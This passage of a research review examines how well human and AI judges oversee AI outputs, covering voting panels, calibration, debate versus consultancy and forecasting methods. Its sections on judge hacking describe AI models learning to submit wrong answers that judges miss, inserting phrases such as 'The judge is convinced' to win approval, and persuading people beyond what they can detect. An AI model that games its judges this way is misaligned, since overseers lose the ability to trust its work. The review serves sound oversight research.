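Seventy-two groups are too few to show whether even these small gains are real. Simple voting was correct in 45 of them, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 51% to 73%. Measuring that accuracy to within four percentage points would take about 560 groups. Weighted voting was correct in only two more groups than simple voting, a difference that could easily be luck.

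The small benefit is about what probability theory predicts. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Voting amplifies judges' tendency to be right or wrong. Judges who are right 59% of the time would reach 63% by voting, those who are right 88% of the time would reach 96%, and those who are right only 45% of the time would fall to 43%. This helps explain why the groups' accuracy rose by 19 points when their members' accuracy rose by only 13. Before the debate, individuals were right slightly less than half of the time, so voting tended to lower their accuracy.

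The same pattern appears when the groups are split by what their members believed at the start. In 36 groups, most members had at first chosen the true general claim. After the debate, these groups' votes were right 83% of the time, compared with 70% for individuals who had started with that claim. In the other 36 groups, most members had started with the false claim. Their votes were right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for individuals who had started with that claim. Debate had helped these individuals a great deal, but they were still wrong more often than right, so voting did not help them further.

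### Pooling judges who are usually right

Khan and colleagues had four to eight people judge each question under each protocol, so they could calculate how panels of different sizes would have done. They averaged over every possible panel and tried four rules: follow the most confident judge, follow the majority, add up the confidence given to each answer, or square the confidences before adding them. The third rule can give a different answer from a majority vote. If one judge gives answer A 95% and two others give it 45%, the majority picks B, but A has the higher total, 185 to 115.

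All four rules improved accuracy. The two that added up confidence did best, raising accuracy after debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This is close to what independent judges would achieve, so it seems that most judges on a panel rarely made the same mistake. With only 47 questions, however, the difference between 95% and 98% is just one or two questions. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling corrected careless judging or made up for weak arguments by the honest debater.

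Pooling also helped human judges in consultancy. But the researchers assigned each consultant's answer at random, so a panel assembled afterwards could include some people who had heard the case for A and others who had heard the case for B. Such a panel had collectively heard both sides, much as it would in a debate, so the improvement is not good evidence that a vote protects people from a dishonest consultant.

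The tests with AI judges avoid this problem. Khan and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo several times on the same material and took the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy after debates by four percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors. Further votes added nothing. After consultancies, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

The formula for three judges shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant is honest and 20% when the consultant is dishonest, averaging 55%. If its repeated verdicts varied independently, the majority of three would be right 97% of the time with an honest consultant and 10% with a dishonest one, averaging 54%. Voting makes the judge's verdicts more consistent, including the wrong verdicts it usually gives when a consultant is deceiving it.

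### Discussion raised confidence but not accuracy

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 127 people discussed the debate with one another. Afterward, 6 of them switched to the right answer and 7 to the wrong one, but the group's average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Short discussions did improve people's estimates in the Buenos Aires experiment described earlier. This may be because people estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower can each contribute something they know, whereas the debate judges had all read the same transcript and knew little else about the subject.

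Carro and colleagues did not measure calibration. They report no Brier scores or calibration curves, and they recorded confidence on a scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" rather than as a probability. A person guessing between the two statements might have answered either 0 or 50.

They did measure selective accuracy. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts, or about 60. Confidence therefore helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and weighted voting depends on this. But a quarter of the verdicts rated 85 or higher were wrong, so if the ratings are read as probabilities, those judges were overconfident by at least ten points. Confident verdicts were far more reliable in the story experiment by Khan and colleagues.

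Changes within each condition are more informative than the levels, because everyone used the same scale throughout. Consultancy widened the gap between average confidence and accuracy from 6 points to 25, while plain debate narrowed it from 17 to 10. Discussion with other people widened it from 3 to 9. An organisation that lets its judges confer after a debate should collect their verdicts and confidence before they confer.

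### Panels that mix people and AI

In the mixed panels, each person discussed the debate with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Nine people switched to the right answer during the discussion and six to the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose by another five points.

The AI members improved after reading the debate but lost most of that gain in the discussion. Carro and colleagues had instructed one of them to start from the true general claim and the other from the false one. The first rose from 84% right to 99% after the debate, then fell to 88% after the discussion. The second rose from 22% to 33%, then fell to 24%.

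This design is weak evidence about the mixed panels that an organisation would use. The two AI members were primed to disagree, so the person in effect heard a second debate. The two models gave the same answer in only about a third of the rooms, so in a majority vote the person would usually have decided the outcome. An organisation would let the models give their own views. In the same study, five commercial models with no assigned belief were right 79% to 96% of the time after debates, mostly because they already knew the facts. A person on a panel with two such models could have done well by deferring to them, but this would not work on questions that the models cannot answer either.

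### When AI judges share their mistakes

Carro and colleagues also built panels entirely from AI judges and gave most members of each panel either the true or the false general belief. After the debates, a simple vote was right 53.8% of the time with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.3% with seven. Neither figure was reliably better than before the debate. When the majority had received the false belief, the vote was right only 12% of the time with three judges and 21% with seven.

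Discussion made the judges conform. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that combined different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels made of one model fell slightly. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the models from the effect of the personas.

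Judges with the false belief were usually less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly, so weighting their votes by confidence would tend to favour the wrong answer. This pattern may partly reflect the researchers' instruction that the models answer from the assigned belief.

AI judges share many errors even when nobody assigns them a belief. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of four collections. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and SNLI), which of two explanations fits a situation (AlphaNLI), and which of two AI answers is better (RewardBench).

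| Collection | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so using models from different developers did not guarantee different errors. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, apart from one method that was too unstable to rely on.

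A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the majority verdict was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random. Unanimous verdicts were also right more often than split ones (91% against 63%), so an organisation could sensibly send the split cases to an expert. But 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, which suggests that the judges shared some mistakes, because nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

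Kohli estimates that human annotators are about twice as independent as the models. This comparison favours people because the study treated the answer chosen by most of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake shared by most people would count as correct. The result therefore does not show that human panels avoid shared errors. The RewardBench figures do not depend on that majority, and they confirm that the models make shared errors.

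Repeated votes from one model are usually even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 when the same judge was sampled several times on one set of questions. Predictions of the panels' accuracy were typically off by eight or nine points if they assumed independence, but by less than one if they took the correlation into account. Panels that mixed models also did worse than independent judges would have.

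In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the main judge, a decision model called Jev, made 83 confident errors on items that all the other judges had also scored. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, but a second panel would not have caught the rest. A debater could also gain the most from learning to exploit shared errors of this kind (judge hacking).

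These measurements of shared errors come from judges who had not heard a debate. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of AI judges debate each other, but they did not measure how this changed the correlation between the judges' errors. An opponent who points out a flaw could correct an error that the whole panel shares, but a persuasive false argument could mislead every judge. Researchers could test this by having the same panel answer before and after each debate and comparing how strongly the judges' errors correlate.

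## Which intervention gains most on a common scale?

Grouping the best forecasters into elite teams was associated with the largest gain: their Brier scores were about half those of untrained people working alone. Averaging several people's forecasts cut error by about a quarter, teamwork by 18%, debate by 15% and training by 8%. Consultancy raised error by 26%. These percentages give a fair ranking of the tournament's methods, but they do not show whether debate is better or worse than any of them, because debate judges had a different task and started from a worse score.

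### The comparison

The tournament papers mostly use a scale from 0 to 2 and the debate experiment uses one from 0 to 1, but a percentage change is the same on either scale. The training and team figures below come from the second year of the experiments by Mellers and colleagues, for the middle two weeks of each question. The debate and consultancy figures come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and compare judges before and after they heard the arguments. For averaging, Satopää and colleagues report a net gain of about 0.05 among untrained people working alone. An earlier paper by the same team, *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), reports that such people scored about 0.21 individually. The overconfidence figures come from the three-year analysis by Moore and colleagues.

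| Method | Brier score | Change | Random assignment? | Calibration alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.39 to 0.36 | −8% | Mostly | Overconfidence down from 4.3 to 2.0 points | 45 minutes, once |
| Teamwork | 0.39 to 0.32 | −18% | Mostly | Down from 4.3 to 2.8 points, possibly by chance | Up to 15 people; time not measured |
| Training and teamwork | 0.39 to 0.28 | −28% | Mostly | Down from 4.3 to 0.7 points | Both of the above |
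| Elite teams | 0.39 to 0.19 | −51% | No, picked by record | Better than trained teams; some overconfidence left | A year of scored forecasts, then far more forecasting |
| Averaging | about 0.21 to 0.16 | about −24% | Not needed: same forecasts | Tends towards underconfidence | About five people per question |
| Debate | 0.272 to 0.231 | −15% | No | Typical gap of at least 15 points remains | 11 minutes per claim, two AI debaters |
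| Consultancy | 0.266 to 0.335 | +26% | No | Typical gap of at least 29 points | 11 minutes per claim, one AI consultant |

The first four rows use the scale from 0 to 2, and the last three the scale from 0 to 1.

Ranking the interventions by how much they reduced overconfidence would put training ahead of teamwork, even though training improved the Brier score less than half as much.

The choice of period matters too. The next table shows how far each group's score was below that of untrained people working alone.

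| Method | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Teamwork | 17% | 18% | 38% |
| Training and teamwork | 13% | 28% | 38% |
| Elite teams | 46% | 51% | 73% |

Elite teams ranked first and training alone ranked last in every period. But trained teams beat untrained ones only in the middle two weeks, so the 28% in the main table probably overstates what training adds to a team.

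### How the starting point affects the percentages

Before the debates, judges scored 0.272, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Answering that way would have cut their error by 8%, about half the reduction achieved with debate. After the debates, judges scored 0.231, still worse than the 0.195 scored by untrained forecasters who had received no help. This does not mean the debate judges were less skilled, since the COVID-19 claims may have been harder.

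Part of the gain from any method could also come simply from no longer overestimating how often things change. In the data that Satopää and colleagues analysed, about 19% of the yes-or-no questions ended in a change to the status quo. Nobody knew this figure in advance, but someone who gave every change a probability of 19% would have scored about 0.15. Thirty days before the questions were settled, untrained people working alone scored 0.21 and trained ones 0.19. Trained teams did slightly better than the constant forecast, at 0.14, and elite forecasters did much better, at 0.08.

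### Separating bias, information and noise

Two methods can lower the Brier score equally while correcting different kinds of error. Satopää and colleagues distinguish three kinds with the example of a forecaster who estimates the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should answer 25%.

Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation reflects information because it tracks the truth. A forecaster who believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before either toss instead of 25%, which is bias. A third forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. This person's forecasts also vary between 50% and 0%, but the variation is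 noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

The model applies the same idea to real events:

1. Each event has a hidden total Z*, the sum of everything that pushes for or against it. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Z* follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and its mean determines how often such events happen.
2. A forecaster forms an impression Z of that total. On average, Z differs from Z* by μ, the bias. The covariance of Z with Z* is γ, the information, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Z has a total variance of γ + δ, where δ is the noise.
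3. The forecaster is unaware of the bias and noise and treats Z as a sound but incomplete reading of Z*. The stated probability is therefore Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability.
4. The researchers estimate μ, γ and δ for two groups from many forecasts and outcomes. They then calculate how much of the difference in expected Brier score comes from each.

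The assumption in step 3 that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise is essential. If they knew, they would correct for both, and their forecasts would no longer reveal either.

Step 4 is complicated because the value of removing one kind of error depends on which other errors remain. Suppose people answer 0% or 100% at random about events that happen half of the time. They score 0.5. If the noise is removed first, they say 50% every time and score 0.25, and complete information then lowers the score to 0. If they receive the information first, the score doesn't change because their answers are still random, and removing the noise then lowers it by the full 0.5. The researchers average over all possible orders, which in this example credits noise reduction with 0.375 and information with 0.125.

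### What training, teamwork and selection changed

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled, using 87 to 191 questions per comparison. The table shows each contribution as a percentage of the comparison group's expected Brier score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
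| Training, people in teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| Teamwork, untrained | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| Teamwork, trained | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Elite against trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 | 33.3 |
| Elite against untrained people alone | 15.0 | 8.1 | 23.5 | 46.6 |

Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to correct biases. This fits the idea that reference classes were its most useful part. A forecaster who starts from the frequency of similar past events is less likely to be swayed by the day's news or mood.

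Teamwork reduced all three kinds of error, and about half of its gain came from reducing noise. Lower noise also accounted for half of the elite forecasters' lead. The estimate for bias is much less certain for elite forecasters, who had only a 73% probability of being less biased than trained teams.

Bias here means consistently overestimating or underestimating the probability of change. Overconfidence counts as noise, because random variation pushes well-calibrated forecasts too far towards 0% and 100%. A fall in noise can therefore appear as better calibration, better resolution or both, so we cannot use the model to work out how much of each method's gain came from calibration.

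The model may also overstate noise. It assumes that everyone in a group has the same bias, so if one person always expects change and another never does, it counts their disagreement as noise. Its published estimates also imply Brier scores of about 0.25 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for elite forecasters, but the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. This may be because the researchers replaced forecasts of exactly 0% with 0.01%, which is extreme on the model's scale.

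The model did pass a direct test in which participants predicted how computer players would behave in a repeated game. The researchers added information, noise or bias to what participants saw, and the model detected each change. The finding that noise matters most is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### What the model implies for debate

Training gave lone forecasters no new information about the events, but judges can learn new information from a debate. If debate helps mainly by informing judges, its benefit should add to that of methods that reduce noise. The benefit might even be larger for judges who are already less noisy, as the example of people who answer at random suggests.

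Consultancy resembles the unrelated coin toss because the consultant defends a randomly chosen answer, so a judge who is swayed by it adds noise to the verdict. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges sided with the consultant 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 63% when the consultant was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but mostly accepted whichever side they heard. Of the 140 judges' verdicts that were right before a consultant argued the opposite, about half ended up wrong.

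Debate removes this source of noise because every judge hears both sides. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that Brier scores varied less in debates than in consultancies, both from question to question and from judge to judge. Debate can still add noise when one debater happens to argue better, and it can add bias if judges tend to favour one kind of answer, such as "true".

Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. They use this to explain why their AI judges gained little. Those judges either already knew the facts or were told to start from a false belief, whereas Khan and colleagues' AI judges could not have known the stories. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges who were less confident before the debate improved by about four percentage points more than the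 others, but this difference could easily be chance.

### Experiments that combine methods

Adding up the gains in the main table would overstate their combined effect, because training, teamwork, selection and averaging all reduce noise, and each leaves less for the next to remove. In the experiments by Mellers and colleagues, for instance, teamwork helped trained people less than untrained ones.

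Averaging overlaps with the other methods in the same way. In their work on combining forecasts, Satopää and colleagues found that noise reduction contributed less when the forecasters were already teammates. For elite forecasters, none of the more elaborate formulas that work without past results did reliably better than a simple average. For untrained people, adjusting the average to correct past bias and underconfidence worked about as well alone as it did combined with weighting people by accuracy and dropping old forecasts. Prediction markets did best at drawing out information spread among different people.

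Selection also matters less once forecasts are combined. Paal reports in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that the best combined forecasts from elite teams beat the combined forecasts of all the project's participants by 10%. This is far less than elite forecasters' 51% lead over untrained individuals. An organisation that can afford many ordinary judges may therefore have less need to find exceptional ones.

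The experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing debate with forecasting methods. It measured accuracy, so its results do not belong in the main table, but they can be expressed as changes in the number of wrong answers. Debate reduced wrong answers by about 20%. Majority voting afterwards removed another 3 to 9%, which could be due to chance, and discussion removed none. The experiment did not include training or selection.

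### What the methods cost

Training takes the least time per judgment of the methods. Forecasters answered an average of 65 questions in the second year, so a 45-minute course works out to about 40 seconds per question.

Elite teams put in much more effort, with each member making roughly 740 forecasts a year, compared with about 100 for members of ordinary teams. The Good Judgment Project paid them no more than anyone else, but an employer would have to pay for the time. As Paal points out, the project never measured how long its forecasters worked, so nobody knows how much of the elite forecasters' lead came from longer research.

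A tournament run by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment did measure how long forecasters took. Its 1,375 participants answered 240 questions over three years and could not update a forecast after the first week. They spent an average of 1.3 minutes per question, and the most accurate 2% spent 1.8 minutes. As Paal notes, these times seem too short for much research.

The top Norwegian forecasters had neither training nor elite teammates. Relative to the other participants, they were still about as accurate as the Good Judgment Project's elite forecasters were in their first forecasts (standardised scores of −0.36 and −0.37). This suggests that selection can work without training or elite teammates, although luck would explain part of the top 2%'s lead if they were picked and scored on the same questions. Paal adds that the tournament did not confirm the benefits of training and teamwork,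 but it hardly tested them because its best forecasters had neither.

The whole Norwegian tournament took less than half a year of one researcher's work, most of it spent writing questions. Preparing test cases would probably take the most work in selecting judges of AI outputs too.

A debate took each judge about 11 minutes per claim, the same as a consultancy, so choosing debate over consultancy requires no extra human time. Averaging five people's unaided verdicts might take less time than either, since five of the Norwegian forecasters together spent less than seven minutes on a question. This assumes that people could judge an AI's answer as quickly, and averaging would help only if the five knew enough to judge the answer without hearing the arguments.

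## Do gains from forecasting carry over to judging AI outputs?

Training people, having them work in teams and averaging their judgments should help them judge AI outputs in ordinary use, because much of the benefit of these methods comes from reducing random error. The methods protect people much less when an AI is trained to win its judge's approval, because the AI can learn to produce the few outputs that even a well-calibrated judge gets wrong. The evidence that most closely links forecasting to judging AI outputs comes from studies of people who forecast with an AI's help. The results are mixed, and the studies do not isolate the effect of calibration.

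### What the two tasks have in common

Forecasters and overseers both weigh incomplete evidence and state a probability, so some habits should be useful in both roles. For example, both can start from a base rate, such as how often prime ministers leave office or how often a model has been right on similar tasks. Satopää and colleagues found that tournament training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Overseers' judgments are also noisy, and their confidence can rise just because an explanation is longer. Averaging judgments reduces random errors whatever the subject.

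There are also reasons to doubt that the gains carry over. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that calibration learned on one task carries over only partly to others. Reference classes can also mislead. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4o's usual accuracy would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on the harder trivia questions. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, which is the closest to a direct test, calibration feedback helped people use AI advice better overall, but not when the AI was wrong.

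### Overseers may never learn the right answer

Someone who forecasts an election soon learns who won, but an overseer may never learn whether a safety analysis was sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that science has progressed despite poor individual judgment because later results exposed earlier mistakes. This kind of correction works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and with advanced AI it could come too late.

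Selecting forecasters and weighting them by accuracy require known outcomes or a substitute, but training depends less on feedback. Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones from the start of the first year, before outcomes could have taught them much.

The debate experiments may overstate how well judges would do without feedback. Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer after each debate, and their judges took part in an average of about 20 sessions each. A talk on the same line of research, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes such feedback as effectively training the judge. A judge who sees the answers can learn, for example, how often an unanswered objection turned out to be decisive. An overseer cannot learn this way from questions that nobody can answer.

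### Judge hacking

The events in a forecasting tournament do not depend on the forecaster's blind spots. But when a developer rewards an AI for a judge's approval, training reinforces whatever earned approval before, including arguments that worked only because the judge made a mistake. This is called judge hacking, and it can happen even if the AI does not intend it.

A small error can then matter a great deal if it is predictable. Suppose half of an AI's answers are right. A judge passes all of the right answers and finds the flaw in 98% of the wrong ones. The other 2% contain a kind of mistake that this judge never notices, such as a misquoted statute. The share of passed answers that are right is

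0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 98%

so a judge who passes them with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose the AI has learned from past verdicts which answers pass. Whenever it cannot find the right answer, it drafts 100 wrong ones and submits one that the judge will miss, if there is one. The chance that at least one draft contains the unnoticed mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 86.7%. If the AI still solves half of the questions, the share of passed answers that are right becomes

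0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.867) = 54%

The judge has not changed but is now overconfident by 44 percentage points. A second judge who misses 10% of flaws at random would do better, though average calibration on earlier outputs would have favoured the first judge. Only 91% of the answers the second judge passes are right at first, but the figure stays at 91% because no feature of an answer predicts the misses, so the AI cannot learn to exploit them.

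Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed the effect with AI judges. Wang trained two small language models on arithmetic word problems and rewarded them when a judge accepted their solutions. The judge saw each problem and solution but no answer key. In 12 pairings of model and judge, accuracy on 200 new problems never rose by more than four percentage points on average. With one judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded the larger model for right answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the approval reward was what held that model back. (The smaller model did not clearly improve under either reward.)

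Better judges were harder to fool, but they too accepted more wrong solutions as training went on. The best one began with an AUC of 0.885, far above the roughly 0.6 that people reached in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. It accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong solutions at first and 47% after 100 steps of training. It also accepted a solution from the larger model that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41. These were small models on easy problems, but Wen and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges.

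Debate may not protect judges from their cognitive biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges shifted towards the side whose arguments exploited a cognitive bias. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, but none of the ways of reasoning the researchers identified protected people from the bias. Few judges used each way of reasoning, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

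An opponent seems to slow judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), AI judges supplied the reward. Without an opponent, the answering model learned tricks such as inserting "The judge is convinced". With a critic, a deliberately weakened judge was much less reliable than a standard one. Letting the answering model reply to the critic raised accuracy with the weakened judge nearly to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. Both judges' verdicts still became less reliable during training, at a similar rate.

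In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, consultancy with a fixed AI judge became less accurate as the consultant grew more capable, while debate held steady. When the judge kept learning from the arguments it faced, the two procedures did about equally well. Part of debate's value may therefore be that it protects judges who cannot learn from their mistakes.

The human debate experiments involved little pressure of this kind. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that their main goal was to win and forbade them to concede, but did not train them on human verdicts. Debate's lead over consultancy in such experiments may grow or shrink once developers train debaters that way.

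### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against people with strong incentives to persuade, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

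The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

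In the most worrying result for oversight, listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. A judge who based their confidence on that impression would have almost no resolution. UK AISI asks whether people can judge an AI expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, as they sometimes can with human experts, and these results suggest that they can't.

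In another of the experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The effects on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but this does little to protect an organisation whose overseers approve or reject an output within minutes, before the effects have faded.

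The experiments do not measure calibration, because policy opinions cannot be scored as right or wrong. They also resemble consultancy more than debate, since nobody argued the other side. If two equally fluent AIs oppose each other, their persuasive skill may largely cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. It will not cancel out if inventing claims is quicker than refuting them. A strict word limit is an easy precaution, and the debate experiments already use one.

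### Practice cases, mixed panels and models of the judge's errors

The expert-checked cases suggested earlier for scoring judges can also restore some feedback. To catch judge hacking, they should include recent outputs that judges accepted, because a fixed set of old cases will not contain the mistakes that training has since made more common. If experts recheck 60 randomly chosen accepted outputs and find no errors, the error rate among accepted outputs is probably below 5%. Checking ten would almost certainly have exposed the collapse in the example above, where the chance of all ten being right was only 0.2%. The organisation would have to repeat the check after each round of training. The check fails if the experts miss the same errors as the judges, or if the AI can recognise the test cases and behaves differently on them.

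A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes, so adding AI judges does little by itself. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents conformed less to the group when each received different evidence. Human panels could similarly split the work, with one member checking the sources and another the calculations.

Signal detection theory offers a way to model a judge's errors. It separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, called d′, from a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, called c:

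d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers the judge accepts, F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting.

In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.66 (a weak ability to discriminate) and a c of −0.66 (a strong leaning to accept). A judge with the same d′ and no leaning would be right 63% of the time, compared with the actual 60.5%. For the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues, the same calculation gives 76% without the leaning, compared with the actual 74%. Telling these judges to be more sceptical would therefore have raised their accuracy by two or three percentage points at most. To do much better, they needed evidence that distinguished honest consultants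 from dishonest ones.

The method is more useful if an organisation estimates d′ separately for each kind of flaw. A judge might have a d′ of 2 for arithmetic slips but close to 0 for misquoted sources. Training an AI on that judge's ratings could then reward misquotation, so outputs that rely on quotations should go to another judge or through a software check. These estimates cover only flaws that someone has thought to test for.

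*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions from some distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. In the proposed debate, one AI, Alice, defends a claim, and another, Bob, attacks it and may also change some of the human's answers. The idea seems to be that Alice should win only with arguments that survive a few human mistakes. The assumption is demanding because the error rate must stay within ε on the questions that come up in the debate. In the example of the 100 drafts, the judge missed 2% of flaws on the original mix of wrong answers but 87% on the mix that the AI chose to submit.

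Another approach limits what the AI can gain by choosing its arguments. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person checks details picked at random, such as one of the J requirements of a conference schedule. If the schedule contains a conflict, each check finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI says. But a person who gets each check right 98% of the time would approve a faultless schedule after 20 checks only 67% of the time. The guarantee also requires a task that can be divided into checkable parts, and many judgments about AI safety cannot be divided this way.

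### Forecasters who consult an AI

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether an AI assistant improves people's forecasts, and what happens when the assistant is bad. In November 2023, 991 people estimated six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea in December. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three assistants, which they had to consult at least once:

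- GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster.
- GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
- An older, weaker model that would not make forecasts, as a control.

The overconfident assistant was much less accurate on its own than the superforecasting assistant. For example, it overestimated the number of sea arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the other. People who used the overconfident assistant still made smaller errors than the control group. The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, confused many participants and changed the results considerably.

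| | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Over all six questions, the assistants reduced average error by 24% and 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the Bitcoin question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the other by 29%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers decided to leave that question out only after seeing the data.

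The overconfident assistant lowered the average error but nearly doubled the median in the last row. Schoenegger and colleagues present the medians as each group's combined forecast, though their description would also fit the error of the group's middle member. The assistant could have had both effects if it mainly prevented wild guesses. Participants could type any number, and before the researchers trimmed extreme values, the groups' errors differed by up to a thousandfold on some questions. Even a biased assistant can give people a rough idea of how large a number should be. Someone who only accepts or rejects an AI's answer can't make a wild numerical guess, so this benefit may not carry over.

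The experiment did not measure calibration directly, because participants gave single numbers without probabilities. It also had no group without AI. The overconfident assistant was careless rather than adversarial, because nobody rewarded it for being believed.

A newer pilot suggests that how people use an AI matters a lot. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people in teams of three forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with or without a language model. Each person entered their own probability, and Ming later sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

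| Forecasters | People | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 AI users averaged a score of about 0.136, only slightly better than without AI. Those who used the model to check a guess did worse than someone answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it, similar to the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues described.

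General reasoning ability predicted accuracy among people working alone but not among those using AI. If that result holds, choosing overseers for their forecasting ability could miss the people who work best with a model.

The pilot is too weak to support firm conclusions. Ming did not assign people to a way of working, and two of the three groups had only nine members. The 95% interval for the average score of the 35 people who worked without AI ran from 0.144 to 0.150. This is surprisingly narrow, because each person answered only ten questions, so luck should have spread their scores widely. Ming also excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible and points to an error in the data. A larger, preregistered study is in preparation.

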